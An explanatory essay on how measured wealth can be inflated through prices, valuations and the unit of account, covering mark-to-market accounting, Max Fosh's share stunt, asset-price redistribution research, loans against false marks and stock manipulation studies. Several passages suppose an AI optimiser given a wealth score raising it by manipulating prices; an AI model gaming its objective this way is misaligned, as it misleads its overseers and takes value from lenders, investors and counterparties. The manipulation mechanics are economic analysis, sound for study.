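# Inflating measured wealth by manipulating prices, valuations and the unit of account

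## What a wealth score adds up

Accountants, lenders and the compilers of rich lists measure wealth as a sum of money. They multiply the quantity of each thing a person or firm owns by its price on a chosen date, add up the results and subtract the debts. The UN Statistics Division calls the result net worth in the draft 2025 edition of the international standard for national accounts. Inflating measured wealth means raising that sum by manipulating the prices, or the unit they are expressed in, while the owner gains little or nothing to use or spend.

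The price at which a holding stands in the accounts on a given date is its *mark*. Adding up an owner's holdings at their marks gives *marked wealth*:

W = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ − D

Each q is a quantity (200 shares, one flat), each p is the mark for one unit of that thing, and D is what the owner owes. The sum only makes sense if every p is in the same unit, called the *numeraire*. This is usually a currency, though it could be gold or wheat. When someone judges or rewards an agent by W or a similar number, that number is the agent's *wealth score*. An *optimiser* is any agent, human, corporate or artificial, that searches for ways to raise its score.

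### Command over labour and goods

An older account defines wealth by what the owner can get with it. Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), wrote that people are rich or poor according to how far they can afford the necessaries, conveniences and amusements of life. Under a division of labour, other people make nearly all of those things, so how rich someone is depends on how much of other people's labour, or its produce, they can command. Smith quotes Hobbes's remark that wealth is power, but says that the power a fortune directly conveys is "the power of purchasing", though it may also help its owner to win political or military power.

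*Real command over goods* means the bundles of goods and services that an owner could obtain with what it holds. Smith wanted to measure it in labour, which he thought was the only thing whose value never changes. That claim is hard to accept, since a wage is a price like any other, and Smith concedes that labour seems expensive to employers in some years and cheap in others. Nothing below depends on the claim, because a basket of bread, rent and haircuts would work equally well as a measure.

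Smith also explains why people reckon in money anyway. A butcher sells his beef for money and uses the money to buy bread, so it comes naturally to him to say that meat is worth threepence a pound rather than so many loaves. The habit does no harm in everyday trade, because at any one time and place more money buys proportionately more labour and goods. Money is then an exact measure of command over them, but Smith adds that this holds "at the same time and place only".

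For an ordinary saver, the two accounts of wealth agree. Suppose a saver holds 200 shares in a large listed company at £30 each, and millions of the company's shares trade every day. The saver's marked wealth is £6,000. The saver can sell all 200 shares this afternoon without moving the price, and if the going wage is £15 an hour, the proceeds will pay for 400 hours of work. If the share price rises to £33 and the wage stays the same, marked wealth and command over labour both rise by a tenth, to £6,600 and 440 hours. The saver is a *price-taker*, an agent too small for its trades to change any price.

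The agreement holds only if the saver is too small to move prices. Selling the shares must not lower the share price, and spending the proceeds must not raise wages or the prices of goods. Someone who tried to turn a twelve-figure fortune into wheat in a single week would drive up the price of wheat, even if they had sold their shares without lowering the share price.

### The price of the last share

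The UN Statistics Division defines a market price as the price of one specific exchange between independent parties, and a second exchange of an identical item might well have a different price. The draft standard gives the example of a farmer who sells only a small part of a harvest. That part may sell for more per tonne than the whole harvest would have, in which case valuing the entire crop at the observed price would overstate its value.

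Shares work the same way. In Noahpinion's *Wealth is partly imaginary*, the economist Noah Smith imagines a founder who owns 999,000 of a company's million shares while the public trades the other thousand at $300. The founder's marked wealth is $299.7 million. If the founder started selling, the price would fall with each block, and the cash at the end would come to much less. How much less is hard to know beforehand, because small trades reveal little about the effect of a huge one. The post makes the same point about Netflix, a stock that anybody would call liquid: 40 per cent of the company stood at $52.56 billion on paper when the post appeared, and no one could have raised that sum by selling quickly. (The fall in price that a trader's own selling causes is one side of price impact, and the cash left after it is the holding's realisable value.)

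How much this matters for large companies is open to dispute. In 2018 the economist David Henderson published a defence of price times quantity by his colleague Jeffrey Rogers Hummel, in Econlib's *Does valuing all of a firm's stock at the market price badly overstate the firm's market value?* Hummel was answering the opposite worry, that price times quantity undervalues a firm because holders who refuse to sell must value their shares above the market price. He replied that people hold shares almost entirely for their expected future returns, so valuations differ little between investors, and a small change in price brings out many buyers or sellers. If that is right, the demand curve for shares is nearly flat, and price times quantity neither overstates nor understates a firm's value by much. A reader objected that acquirers pay on average about 40 per cent above the market price for a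 whole company, which would be surprising if the curve were flat. Henderson's answer to that sort of evidence was that a bid also gives investors new information, typically that better managers are coming.

*Market capitalization is semantically invalid*, an essay by a blogger who writes as Blithering Genius, goes much further than either. Each brick in a pile has a mass, so mass times number gives the mass of the pile. Price is a property of the last transaction, so on this view price times number of shares means nothing. That claim is too strong, because for the saver with 200 shares the product is exactly the cash that a sale would bring this afternoon. For the founder with 999,000 shares it is an estimate, and its quality depends on how many informed buyers stand ready just below the current price. Hummel's argument supports that estimate only where there are many such buyers and the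 company has earnings for them to assess.

Max Fosh, a British YouTuber, created such a case in a video posted on 13 February 2022. He registered a company, Unlimited Money Ltd, with the UK's company registry, Companies House, listing its business as the manufacture of macaroni, noodles and similar products, and took ten billion shares in it. According to *World's richest person highlights corporate loophole*, a note by the solicitors Pinney Talfourd, each share had a nominal value of a fraction of a penny. Fosh set up a folding table in London's financial district and, after several people refused, sold one share to a passer-by for £50. She bought it "on a whim", according to NDTV's *Man claims he became world's richest person for 7 minutes*.

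Ten billion shares at £50 each come to £500 billion, which on paper put Fosh ahead of Elon Musk. The 9,999,999,999 shares he kept came to £499,999,999,950, and the £50 he had in cash made up the rest. Business Today's *Here's how a Youtube prankster became world's richest man for 7 mins* (2022) gives the same numbers, but the press reports all retell Fosh's own video without independently confirming it.

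Fosh sent the paperwork to a valuation adviser. The reply, as the video shows it, valued the company at £500 billion on the information provided. It also warned that an accusation of fraud was highly likely because the company had no revenue, and urged him to dissolve it at once. NDTV presumes that the letter came from the authorities, while WFMK's *YouTuber Claims He Became Richest Man in the World for Seven Minutes* and the solicitors attribute the warning to the adviser, which fits the rest of the story better. Fosh returned the £50, and Companies House recorded a voluntary application to strike the company off. Pinney Talfourd thought it unlikely that anyone would see the stunt as a serious attempt to defraud. The firm also pointed out that strict rules govern offering shares to the public and that some breaches are crimes.

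Fosh's fortune was so large because he entered ten billion as the number of shares on a form. With a hundred shares, the same £50 sale would have made him worth £5,000. The £50 was a valid price for the one share, since a real buyer paid it to a real seller. The UN Statistics Division accepts that a single transaction between independent parties can be a market, but it does not apply that price to a whole class of items unless similar items trade in sufficient numbers and in similar circumstances. Fosh had trouble finding a buyer for one share, and there was no visible market for the other 9,999,999,999 at any price.

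Much the same arithmetic has produced larger sums. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, collected the press coverage of the $TRUMP memecoin, a crypto token. By the day after it went on sale, newspapers were multiplying its price by the total number of tokens. Axios concluded that the token made up about 89 per cent of Donald Trump's net worth, and the New York Times put the total at $30 billion. Other papers' figures ranged from about $20 billion to about $70 billion, depending on the hour and the paper. White thinks printing such a figure at all amounts to malpractice.

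### Quantities, prices and the unit

A wealth score can change for three reasons. The owner may hold more or less of something, the price of a holding may move against other prices, or the unit that expresses all the prices may change. For a single holding that goes from quantity q at price p to quantity q′ at price p′, simple algebra separates the first reason from the other two:

p′q′ − pq = p(q′ − q) + q′(p′ − p)

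The first term on the right is the change in quantity times the old price, and the second is the change in price times the new quantity.

National accountants split the second term again. The UN Statistics Division's *Other changes in assets and liabilities accounts*, another draft chapter of the same standard, uses *holding gain* to mean what an owner gains from price changes alone. In its worked example, a corporation starts with 100 shares at 20 each. It buys 15 more at 22, for 330, and later sells 15 at 25, for 375. It ends with 100 shares, now worth 2,500 instead of 2,000, and 45 more in cash. The whole gain of 545 comes from price changes.

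Some of that gain may only match the general rise in prices. The *neutral* holding gain is the rise in value that would let the owner buy the same amount of goods and services as before, and the *real* holding gain is the remainder. If the general price level rose by 10 per cent over the period, the 100 shares would have had to rise in value by 200 to keep their purchasing power. They rose by 500, so the real gain would be 300. A £100 note is still worth £100 after inflation, so its nominal gain is zero and its real gain is negative, while someone who owes £100 makes a real gain of the same size.

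The neutral part is the change in the unit, and it can be very large. Smith reports that gold and silver in Europe lost roughly two thirds of their value in the sixteenth century, after the discovery of the American mines. He also describes a law from Elizabeth I's reign that made colleges take a third of the rent on their leases in corn. By his day, that third was commonly worth nearly twice as much as the two thirds paid in money, although the English coinage had hardly changed. Where rulers had also reduced the silver in the coins, as in Scotland and France, some old money rents had lost almost all their value.

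"Real" here means corrected only for changes in the value of the unit, so deflating by a price index does not protect against a false relative price. Shop prices did not move in the minutes after Fosh sold his share, so at £50 a share nearly the whole £500 billion would count as a real gain.

From here on, inflating a wealth score means raising it through the price or the unit of account. Buying more of something with honestly earned money raises the quantity held, and the score should rise with it. Recording holdings or prices that do not exist is a separate practice. Tax Policy Associates (2025) found UK companies filing false accounts with balance sheets in the billions of pounds, and pointed out that the directors had committed an offence unless they could show that they took all reasonable steps to comply. An auditor catches false entries by checking the ledger against the actual assets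 and transactions. Fosh's ledger would have passed that check, because the shares, the buyer and the £50 were all real.

The boundary is less clear in practice. According to a Noahpinion post, holdings that the failed crypto exchange FTX had carried at $5.5 billion turned out to be worth about $659,000. The post attributes most of the gap to lying and some of it to the common practice of valuing a thinly traded token at its last price. The UN Statistics Division says that prices from manipulative agreements are not market prices and that statisticians should in principle adjust them. But it admits that national accounts often leave them unadjusted because compilers lack the information to adjust them consistently.

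### Wealth as an objective

Wealth is an attractive choice for someone who has to give an AI system a single number to raise, mostly for Smith's reasons. The power of purchasing serves nearly any purpose. It can pay for a hospital, a telescope or a football club, so the designer need not decide in advance which of these is worth having. A wealth score also appears to take no side on values. The UN's accountants see a similar strength in their method, which records what things exchange for and does not try to say what use or satisfaction anyone gets from them. Whether any choice of unit is neutral is a separate question. The score is also easy to compute, since published prices supply most of it every day.

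All of this assumes that more W means more command over goods. That holds for a small trading program in a deep market, for the same reason as with the saver and the 200 shares. But a pound from a higher mark adds as much to W as a pound from a larger holding, and an optimiser will pursue whichever is easier to get. Building a company worth £500 billion takes decades and usually fails, while Fosh got the same figure by filling in an online form and spending an afternoon on the street. A successful optimiser also tends to grow, and the more it owns of an asset, the less it resembles a price-taker. Once it can move prices, W may no longer track its command over goods.

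## When a higher price makes its owner richer

A rise in W can leave an owner no better off even when nobody has manipulated anything. If the saver's 200 shares rise from £30 to £33 each while the company's profits and dividends stay the same, marked wealth rises by £600. The saver can collect that money by selling, but if the saver plans to keep the shares for life and live on the dividends, it is hard to say what the £600 consists of, because the dividends have not changed.

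Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman treat higher asset prices as a shift of resources towards the wealthy, while John Cochrane and Paul Krugman think most of the gain is only on paper. In Krugman's example, a fall in interest rates would have raised the paper value of a nineteenth-century English landowner's estate without changing the income from it. Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Asset-Price Redistribution* that both views are incomplete, because the effect depends on who buys and who sells.

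### Sellers gain and buyers lose

Their measure is the *welfare gain*: the sum of money that, handed to a person at the start, would do as much good as the change in prices. For a single asset it is

Welfare gain = Σ R⁻ᵗ × Salesₜ × Price deviationₜ

with the sum running over the years t = 0 to T. Sales are the units a person sells in year t less the units bought, so they are negative for a buyer. The price deviation is how far the price stands above the level it would otherwise have had. R is one plus the interest rate, and dividing by it once for each year turns later money into its value at the start.

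If the saver sells 20 of the 200 shares this year, the gain is 20 × £3, or £60. Whoever buys those 20 shares loses £60. If the saver never trades, every sales term is zero, so the gain is zero.

The zero comes from two opposing effects on returns. A higher price today raises the return on having held the share until now, but lowers the return on holding it from now on, because the same dividend is a smaller fraction of the price. For the saver who sells 20 shares and keeps 180, the first effect is worth 200 × £3 = £600 and the second costs 180 × £3 = £540, which leaves £60. Fagereng and colleagues call the £600 the *revaluation gain*. The £540 of it that brings no welfare gain is a *paper gain*.

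The result assumes, among other things, that dividends stay fixed and that the price change is small. If the company doubles its dividend, every holder gains, including those who never sell. If the price rises tenfold while the dividend stays the same, a holder who had planned never to sell might decide to sell, and that new opportunity is worth something. So "a holder gains nothing" is accurate for small rises, or for owners who would not sell at any price.

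The most important assumption here is that everyone is a price-taker. An optimiser that raises a price by buying has negative sales when the price deviation is positive, so under the formula it starts with a loss. To recover the loss it has to sell, and its selling pushes the price back down.

### Norway, 1994 to 2019

Norwegian registers contain nearly all the data needed for the formula. Fagereng and colleagues used them to reconstruct the housing, shares, deposits and debts of every adult in the country. They compared actual prices with a hypothetical path on which house prices had kept pace with rents, share prices had kept pace with company payouts, and interest rates had stayed at their level of the early 1990s.

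Compared with that path, the average person gained about $10,000, in 2011 dollars. Individual results ranged from a loss of $185,000 at the 1st percentile to a gain of $273,000 at the 99th. People aged 15 or under at the end of 1993 lost about $13,000 on average, mainly because they went on to buy houses, while the baby boomers gained around $22,000.

Revaluation gains averaged 16.4 per cent of total wealth (which includes future earnings) and were positive for almost everybody, while welfare gains averaged 0.0 per cent. For the richest 1 per cent of each age group, the revaluation gain was 44.5 per cent and the welfare gain 3.1 per cent. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.19, and about one in six of the people in the top fifth for revaluation gains were in the bottom fifth for welfare gains.

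Among people who trade only with one another, the welfare gains and losses add up to zero. Norwegian households came out slightly ahead because they also trade with their government, which lost when interest rates fell. The government saves heavily through its sovereign wealth fund. The exact numbers depend on the imagined path and on a 5 per cent discount rate, and Norway is unusual in that listed shares make up only about 3 per cent of household wealth. But the gap between the two kinds of gain is so large that it probably exists elsewhere too.

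### Income as the change in W

Tax scholars have long used a definition of income that makes no such distinction. Shaviro (2025), in *The Rise, Fall, and Survival of the Haig-Simon Income Definition*, traces it to the American economists Robert Haig and Henry Simons. Haig wrote in 1921 that income is "the money value of the net accretion to one's economic power". Simons made this more exact in 1938, defining income as the market value of what a person consumes during a period plus the change in the market value of what the person owns.

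Haig-Simons income = C + ΔW

Simons had good reasons for using market values. Unlike personal satisfaction, they can be measured, at least in principle. Counting gains only when an asset is sold would also let owners decide when they have an income. But on this definition, the whole £600 is income even for the saver who never sells. Taken literally, the definition also gives Max Fosh an income of about £500 billion in one afternoon, if £50 was the market price of a share.

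Shaviro thinks the definition has lost its old authority but remains a useful tool. ProPublica, for example, treated yearly changes in Forbes's estimates of billionaires' net worth as their income when it calculated how much tax they paid.

Aguiar, Moll and Scheuer (2024), in *Putting the 'Finance' into 'Public Finance'*, work out when the definition is misleading. If a price rises because the asset's expected payments have risen in the same proportion, the revaluation fairly measures the holder's gain. If the price rises for any other reason, the revaluation overstates the gain. Their extreme case is start-ups, which can be valued at a billion dollars with almost no income. They cite a finding that founders receive nothing at exit in more than 80 per cent of American venture capital deals.

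Rewarding an agent for the change in W each quarter means rewarding it for Haig-Simons income that it has not consumed. Fagereng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their formula needs another term if people value the market price of their assets for its own sake. They don't try to measure that term, which is reasonable for Norwegian households, but it is the only term that matters for an optimiser whose objective is a wealth score.

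### Using a high mark without selling

A holder can use an asset's high valuation to obtain goods without selling anything. Other people lend, trade and pay based on valuations, which gives the holder at least four ways to do this.

The first is borrowing. Equitable Growth's *Closing the billionaire borrowing loophole* describes American billionaires who borrow against their shares and live on the loans, avoiding the tax they would owe on a sale. Fox and Liscow (2026), in *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't Buy, Borrow, Die*, used two decades of household data to check how common this is. Each year, the richest 1 per cent borrowed only about 1 to 2 per cent of their economic income, which includes unrealised gains. Those gains were 20 to 40 times larger than the borrowing, so most of the very wealthy do not borrow against most of their gains.

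That average is poor evidence about someone who knows that a mark is false. An honest borrower has to repay, so a loan mostly affects when they receive money, but a borrower who expects the mark to collapse has a strong incentive to borrow as much as possible.

Suppose the accounts carry an asset at 100, a lender advances 60 against it, and its true value is 30. The owner takes the 60 and stops paying. The lender seizes the asset and recovers 30. The owner has given up something worth 30 and kept 60, and so walks away with 30 of other people's money. In general, if the lender advances a fraction λ of the mark M on an asset with true value V, then

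Gain from walking away = λM − V

With λ at 0.6, raising the mark by 10 adds 6 to the gain and leaves V unchanged. If the mark had been accurate, the owner would have lost 40 by defaulting. The trick also fails if the owner has other property that the lender can find and claim. A trader did this in 2022 at Mango Markets, a crypto exchange that lent against marked holdings.

The lender can lose far more than the borrower gains. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, studied firms whose debts a government guarantees, such as American savings banks in the 1980s. Owners who plan to go bankrupt value a dollar paid out to them today in full but a dollar of future earnings at nothing, because it will go to creditors. In the example above, such an owner would take out another 5 in cash even if doing so cut the asset's true value from 30 to 10 and so cost the lender 20.

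Akerlof and Romer explain, in a passage reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Bank Rescue Programs* (2009), that these governments had tried to prevent this by letting firms keep their guarantees only if they met targets for an accounting measure of net worth. But net worth was a small fraction of these firms' total assets, so their owners could easily make more from bankruptcy than from running the firm well.

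Companies can also gain by paying for acquisitions in their own overpriced shares. Shleifer and Vishny (2003) built a model of mergers on this idea in *Stock Market Driven Acquisitions*. Suppose an acquirer has 100 shares that trade at 10 but are worth 5, so the whole firm is worth 500. It issues 50 new shares and swaps them for a target whose value and market price are both 500. The merged firm is worth 1,000, or about 6.67 for each of its 150 shares. The acquirer's original shareholders now own about 667 instead of 500, and the target's shareholders own about 333 instead of 500.

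A takeover target may accept overpriced stock because its owners can sell it much more easily than their own overpriced shares. Chicago Booth's *A Phenomenon of the Market* gives the example of small firms that sold themselves to Cisco, the network equipment maker, for Cisco stock, which their owners could quickly turn into cash. The acquirer talks about synergy because admitting that its shares are too expensive would bring the price down.

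The acquirer can lose this gain by paying too high a premium. Had the acquirer in the example paid 100 new shares instead of 50, each share of the merged firm would be worth 5 and the acquirer's shareholders would have gained nothing. *Acquisitions Driven by Stock Overvaluation* opens with the internet company PSINet, which agreed to buy Metamor in March 2000. Metamor's shares more than doubled in a day, PSINet's fell by 16 per cent, and PSINet filed for bankruptcy in May 2001. By contrast, according to *Direct Evidence on the Market-Driven Acquisitions Theory*, AOL's shareholders came out ahead in the merger with Time Warner because they had paid in overvalued shares, even though the merged firm lost value.

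Fees and bonuses are a third route, and the most direct, because contracts pay them in cash based on the marked value. A manager who charges 2 per cent a year on marked value collects 2 on a fund marked at 100. If the assets are really worth 60, the proper fee is 1.2, and investors overpay by 0.8 a year. Some managers also take a share of unrealised gains, so they earn even more from a high mark. Executive pay can work the same way. A post on the blog New Economic Perspectives, drawing on Akerlof and Romer, describes bank chiefs who used accounting fraud to report record profits, which made them rich even though the profits were fictional and their banks were bound to fail.

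The last route is to cash out at the marked price while others stay in. If ten investors hold equal stakes in a fund marked at 100 but worth 60, one who leaves receives 10 in cash. The other nine share the remaining 50, or about 5.56 each, down from 6. The leaver has gained 4 at the expense of the other nine, who have sold nothing and seen no price change.

Bernard Madoff's fund is the famous case, although his statements were false and no market price supported the balances. According to emptywheel's *The New Bezzle*, the investors who lost money believed they had $57 billion in their accounts. They had put in $17 billion and recovered about $10 billion. Clients who withdrew their stated balances in time were paid with other clients' deposits.

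### A test for the cases that follow

All four routes move goods to the owner of the high mark and leave someone else with less. A method of raising W can therefore have three results, which can be told apart by comparing what the owner and everyone else could obtain with what they could have obtained if the owner had done nothing.

1. The act enlarged what the owner can obtain, at nobody's expense. A company that builds a better factory and pays higher dividends out of the proceeds has done this.
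2. The act took what the owner gained from someone else. The borrower who walks away with 30 has done this, and so has the investor who leaves the fund early. Gains from making a good scarce belong here too, because the buyers pay for them.
3. The act changed only the number. The owner's score is higher, and nobody can obtain more or less than before.

A paper gain becomes a transfer of wealth if somebody later relies on the valuation. Fosh's £500 billion valuation changed only his measured wealth. If a bank had lent him a million pounds against the shares and he had kept the money, the bank would have borne the loss.

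## Buying to raise the price of what one already holds

An owner large enough to move a price can raise W by buying more of what it already owns. The purchase pushes the price up, and the whole holding, including shares bought years ago, is then valued at the new price.

A large buy order can lead market makers, the firms that stand ready to trade with anyone, to raise their price, because the buyer may know something they don't and because filling the order leaves them with less stock than they want to hold. Huberman and Stanzl's *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* divides this effect, called price impact, into a temporary part and a permanent part. The temporary part is what the buyer pays to have the order filled now, and it is gone by the next trade. The permanent part stays in all later prices.

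Albert Kyle's model of 1985 is the standard account of the permanent part. One trader knows what the asset is worth, a crowd of others trade for unrelated reasons, and the market makers see only the sum of everyone's orders. Since they can't tell who is buying, they raise the price a little for every net purchase:

new price = old price + λ × net quantity bought

λ (lambda) is the price change per share. It is large where an insider may know a lot, and small where many uninformed traders give the insider cover. According to Huberman and Stanzl, models of this kind use a straight line because it keeps the mathematics manageable.

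### A million shares at ten dollars

Suppose an agent holds 1,000,000 shares at $10, and each 100,000 shares traded moves the price by $1, so λ is $0.00001 per share. The agent buys another 100,000 shares. The price rises from $10 to $11 as the order fills, so the agent pays an average of $10.50 per share, or $1.05 million in total. It now has 1,100,000 shares marked at $11, for a total of $12.1 million. Subtracting the cash it spent leaves marked wealth of $11.05 million, up from $10 million, so the purchase has added $1.05 million to the score.

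Now suppose the agent sells all 1,100,000 shares. The sale pushes the price from $11 down to zero, at an average of $5.50, and raises $6.05 million. Subtracting the $1.05 million it paid for the extra 100,000 shares leaves $5 million. The agent would have raised the same amount by selling its original 1,000,000 shares without the purchase, which would have pushed the price from $10 down to zero at an average of $5.

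The result doesn't depend on the price falling to zero, which is unrealistic because buyers would turn up well before that for any company with earnings. Selling the first 100,000 shares takes the price from $11 back to $10 and brings in exactly what they cost, leaving the agent with its original shares and cash.

For a holding of Q shares and a purchase of q, the linear model gives

Gain in marked wealth = λq × (Q + q/2)

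The gain depends almost entirely on the size of the existing holding. Someone with 200 of these shares who bought ten more would gain about two cents. The large holder's gain also grows with each round of buying. The next 100,000 shares cost $1.15 million and add $1.15 million to the score. The agent will eventually run out of cash, but a lender who accepts the new valuations can postpone that.

If the impact is only temporary, the agent loses money. Suppose the price is back at $10 the next morning. The agent has 1,100,000 shares worth $11 million and has spent $1.05 million, so it is $50,000 poorer, and the people who sold to it are $50,000 richer. The purchase may still be worthwhile for an agent whose score was taken at the previous day's close, before the price fell.

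### Getting cash out

A trader who wants cash rather than higher measured wealth has to sell the shares, which pushes the price back down. Aggarwal and Wu (2006) call this the unravelling problem in *Stock Market Manipulations*. Whether the scheme can still make money depends on what happens between the purchase and the sale. The table shows what happens to the extra 100,000 shares from the example, before fees.

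| Between buying and selling | Average paid | Average received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling moves the price as much as buying did | $10.50 | $10.50 | $0 |
| Half the rise fades before the sale | $10.50 | $10.00 | −$50,000 |
| Selling moves the price half as much as buying did | $10.50 | $10.75 | $25,000 |
| Other buyers follow and add another $1 | $10.50 | $11.50 | $100,000 |

In the plain linear case the trader breaks even, and loses money if the price impact fades at all or there is any fee. The profitable rows require some asymmetry, and economists have proposed several.

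Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, argued that sales carry less information than purchases. People often have to sell because they need cash, but they rarely have to buy a particular share. A purchase is therefore more likely to come from someone who knows something about the share's value, so it moves the price more than a sale does.

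The strategy in the fourth row works only if other buyers follow. Jarrow (1992), in *Market Manipulation, Bubbles, Corners, and Short Squeezes*, defined a large trader as any investor whose trades change prices, and manipulation as a trading strategy that produces positive "real wealth" without risk. "Real" most naturally means wealth that remains after the sale, so the $1.05 million in the example would not count. He showed that such strategies exist under reasonable assumptions about prices, and gave conditions that rule them out. Aggarwal and Wu summarise his result as showing that profit is possible if there is price momentum, meaning that a rise caused by the trader today tends to raise later prices too.

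*Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) explains why other investors might pay more after a manipulator buys. In its model, every investor is rational and the manipulator knows nothing special about the company. The manipulator can still profit, without cornering the market, if investors think it might be informed. When they see a large purchase, they can't tell whether the buyer has learned of a coming takeover or is only acting as if it had. If enough large buyers really are informed, paying more after a large purchase is sensible on average, and the manipulator can sell at that higher price.

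Aggarwal and Wu added traders who try to work out what insiders know from prices, volumes and rumours. In their model, having more of these traders can make the market easier to manipulate, because they compete with one another for the shares that the manipulator wants to sell.

Huberman and Stanzl asked what form price impact must take if nobody can profit in this way. They define a round trip as a series of trades whose purchases and sales cancel out, and a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. They want to rule out any series of round trips whose expected profit grows without limit, both in dollars and relative to its risk. If the relation between order size and price change stays the same over time, they proved, ruling this out requires the permanent part of the impact to be linear in order size. The temporary part can have a more general form.

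A trader can exploit permanent price impact that isn't proportional to order size. Suppose impact grows with the square root of the order, so that 100,000 shares move the price by $1 but 900,000 move it by only $3. As in their model, each order fills at the price it leads to. A trader makes nine separate purchases of 100,000 shares, at $11, $12 and so on up to $19, for a total of $13.5 million. It then sells all 900,000 in one order, which takes the price down to $16 and brings in $14.4 million, for a profit of $0.9 million. If large orders instead moved the price more than in proportion to their size, the trader could buy shares in small orders, push the price up with one big order and sell in small orders. A learning agent could find either strategy by trial and error.

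Several empirical studies had estimated a curved relation between trade size and price impact. Huberman and Stanzl note that if these estimates are right, price manipulation is feasible in the markets studied. In busy markets, it seems more likely that the studies counted temporary impact as permanent, or that the relation changes over time.

Real markets sometimes offer a profitable round trip. Aggarwal and Wu give the example of a trade by Citigroup on 2 August 2004. The rules of a European bond-trading system obliged dealers to keep quoting prices within narrow limits, so their quotes could only adjust slowly. Citigroup sold €11 billion of about 200 government bonds within two minutes, bought €4 billion back before many of the dealers stopped trading, and made €15 million.

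All of this concerns cash profits. An agent judged on the market value of its holdings never has to sell them, so the fall in price that selling would cause does not protect a wealth score from this manipulation.

### The last minutes of the quarter

Mutual fund managers are in nearly the same position as that agent. An American mutual fund normally calculates its NAV, the stated value of its holdings less its debts, from the day's closing prices. Investors and the press judge managers by their returns up to the end of the quarter and, especially, the end of the year. A manager can therefore raise the reported return by buying more of the stocks the fund already holds just before the close. If the prices then fall back, the next period's return will be lower by about as much. Market regulators regard the practice as illegal.

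*Leaning for the Tape* (Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, 2002) tested whether fund managers push up the prices of shares they hold at the end of a period. It used nine daily indices of fund returns from July 1992 to July 2000, covering small, medium and large companies in three investment styles. After subtracting the return on funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, it estimated how abnormal returns were on the last and first days of each period. If managers were lifting prices, funds should do abnormally well on the last day and abnormally badly on the next. Of the 36 estimates for quarter-ends and year-ends, 35 had the predicted sign. The inflation came to about 0.5 per cent a year for funds in large companies and well over 2 per cent for funds in small ones, where an order of a given size moves the price further. There was little of this pattern at other month-ends.

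The journalist Jason Zweig found that from 1985 to 1995 small-company funds beat the S&P 500 by 1.03 percentage points on the last trading day of the year and trailed it by 0.60 points on the next. Small companies' shares tend to rise around the new year anyway, so the jump alone would be weak evidence of manipulation. The reversal is stronger evidence, because indices of small companies generally beat the market on both days.

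Carhart and colleagues also tested which managers were responsible. The largest reversals belonged to the funds that were already doing best. This fits the incentives, because new money responds much more strongly to differences in performance among top funds than among mediocre ones. Trade records showed a burst of buying and rising prices in the quarter's final minutes, and the effect was strongest in stocks held by the leading funds, even after allowing for company size and recent returns. Carhart and colleagues found no evidence that funds just short of the S&P 500 were inflating their returns to beat it, which would have left unusually few funds with yearly returns just below the index and unusually many just above it.

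The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed why managers placed their orders, and pension funds or hedge funds holding the same stocks may have done some of the buying. Carhart and colleagues conclude only that marking up by mutual funds explains some, if not all, of the inflation. In 2013, Itzhak Ben-David and co-authors reported a similar pattern for hedge funds. They found that the stocks these funds held most heavily had abnormal returns of about 0.3 per cent on the last day of the quarter, most of which reversed the next day.

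Mutual fund investors buy and redeem shares at the NAV, so inflating it also favours those who redeem that day over those who stay or buy in.

### The cases that regulators brought

Aggarwal and Wu studied what happens when manipulators do sell, using 142 cases of stock manipulation they found in the litigation releases of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1990 to 2001. Most cases involved small, thinly traded shares outside the main exchanges. Nearly all the manipulators wanted to raise the price. They were typically people whom others might expect to be informed, such as company insiders, brokers and large shareholders, as one would expect if Allen and Gale are right about why investors follow. Prices rose throughout the manipulation and fell afterwards, and they were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought.

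So unravelling did not stop these people. But the sample is weak evidence about how often it stops others, because it contains only schemes that the SEC noticed and chose to pursue. Someone who bought high, sold low and gave up may never have attracted attention. Most of the cases also involved rumours or trades with oneself, so they don't show that buying alone would have worked.

People who push up the price of shares they hold may turn little of the increase into cash, as in a Chinese case that Aggarwal and Wu describe. Manipulators used about 5.4 billion renminbi in 1999 and 2000 to drive up the shares of China Venture Capital Group, and at one point they controlled more than half of the stock. They traded between their own accounts and fed false statements to the media. The price rose from about 10 renminbi in December 1998 to 84 in February 2000, then fell to 15 by January 2001. The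 principal manipulator made a profit of between 110 and 169 million renminbi, about 2 to 3 per cent of the money used.

### Funds that lift themselves

A fund can also raise the price of its holdings without anyone intending it. When investors put new money into a fund, it usually buys more of the stocks it already holds. If those stocks trade thinly, the buying raises their prices and so the fund's reported return, which attracts more money. Van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina (2024), in *Ponzi Funds*, studied this loop in American exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which disclose their holdings daily. They stress that these funds are not literal Ponzi schemes, since earlier investors gain through market prices rather than direct payments.

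A revised version of the paper, *Self-Inflated Funds* (December 2025), has the simpler formula:

Self-inflated return = θ × f × I

Here f is the day's inflow as a fraction of the fund's assets, θ is the strength of price impact, and I is *fund illiquidity*:

I = (A/V) × (Σ wₙ²/vₙ − 1)

A is the fund's assets and V is the total daily trading, in dollars, in the stocks it holds. For each stock n, wₙ is its share of the fund and vₙ is its share of V. The weight wₙ is squared because the fund spends that fraction of the new money on the stock, and the stock's price rise then counts in the fund's return with the same weight. Subtracting 1 removes the impact the fund would have had if it had spread its money in proportion to trading volume. A fund that spreads its money this way has an I of zero however large it is, although its purchases may well move prices too.

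Suppose a fund splits its money equally between two stocks, one with 90 per cent of the trading and the other with 10 per cent. The bracket comes to 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 − 1, or about 1.78. If the fund's assets equal one day's trading in the two stocks, I is also 1.78. With the estimated θ of about 0.085, an inflow of 1 per cent adds 0.15 per cent to the day's return.

The 2024 version put θ at about 0.78, but it used the square root of f and measured illiquidity differently, so the two values of θ are not comparable. The square root fits daily data better, but the revision uses a straight line in its main text for simplicity. In both versions, van der Beck and colleagues identify θ by comparing liquid and illiquid funds. If inflows merely reflected good news about the stocks, returns should also rise with inflows in liquid funds, but they barely do.

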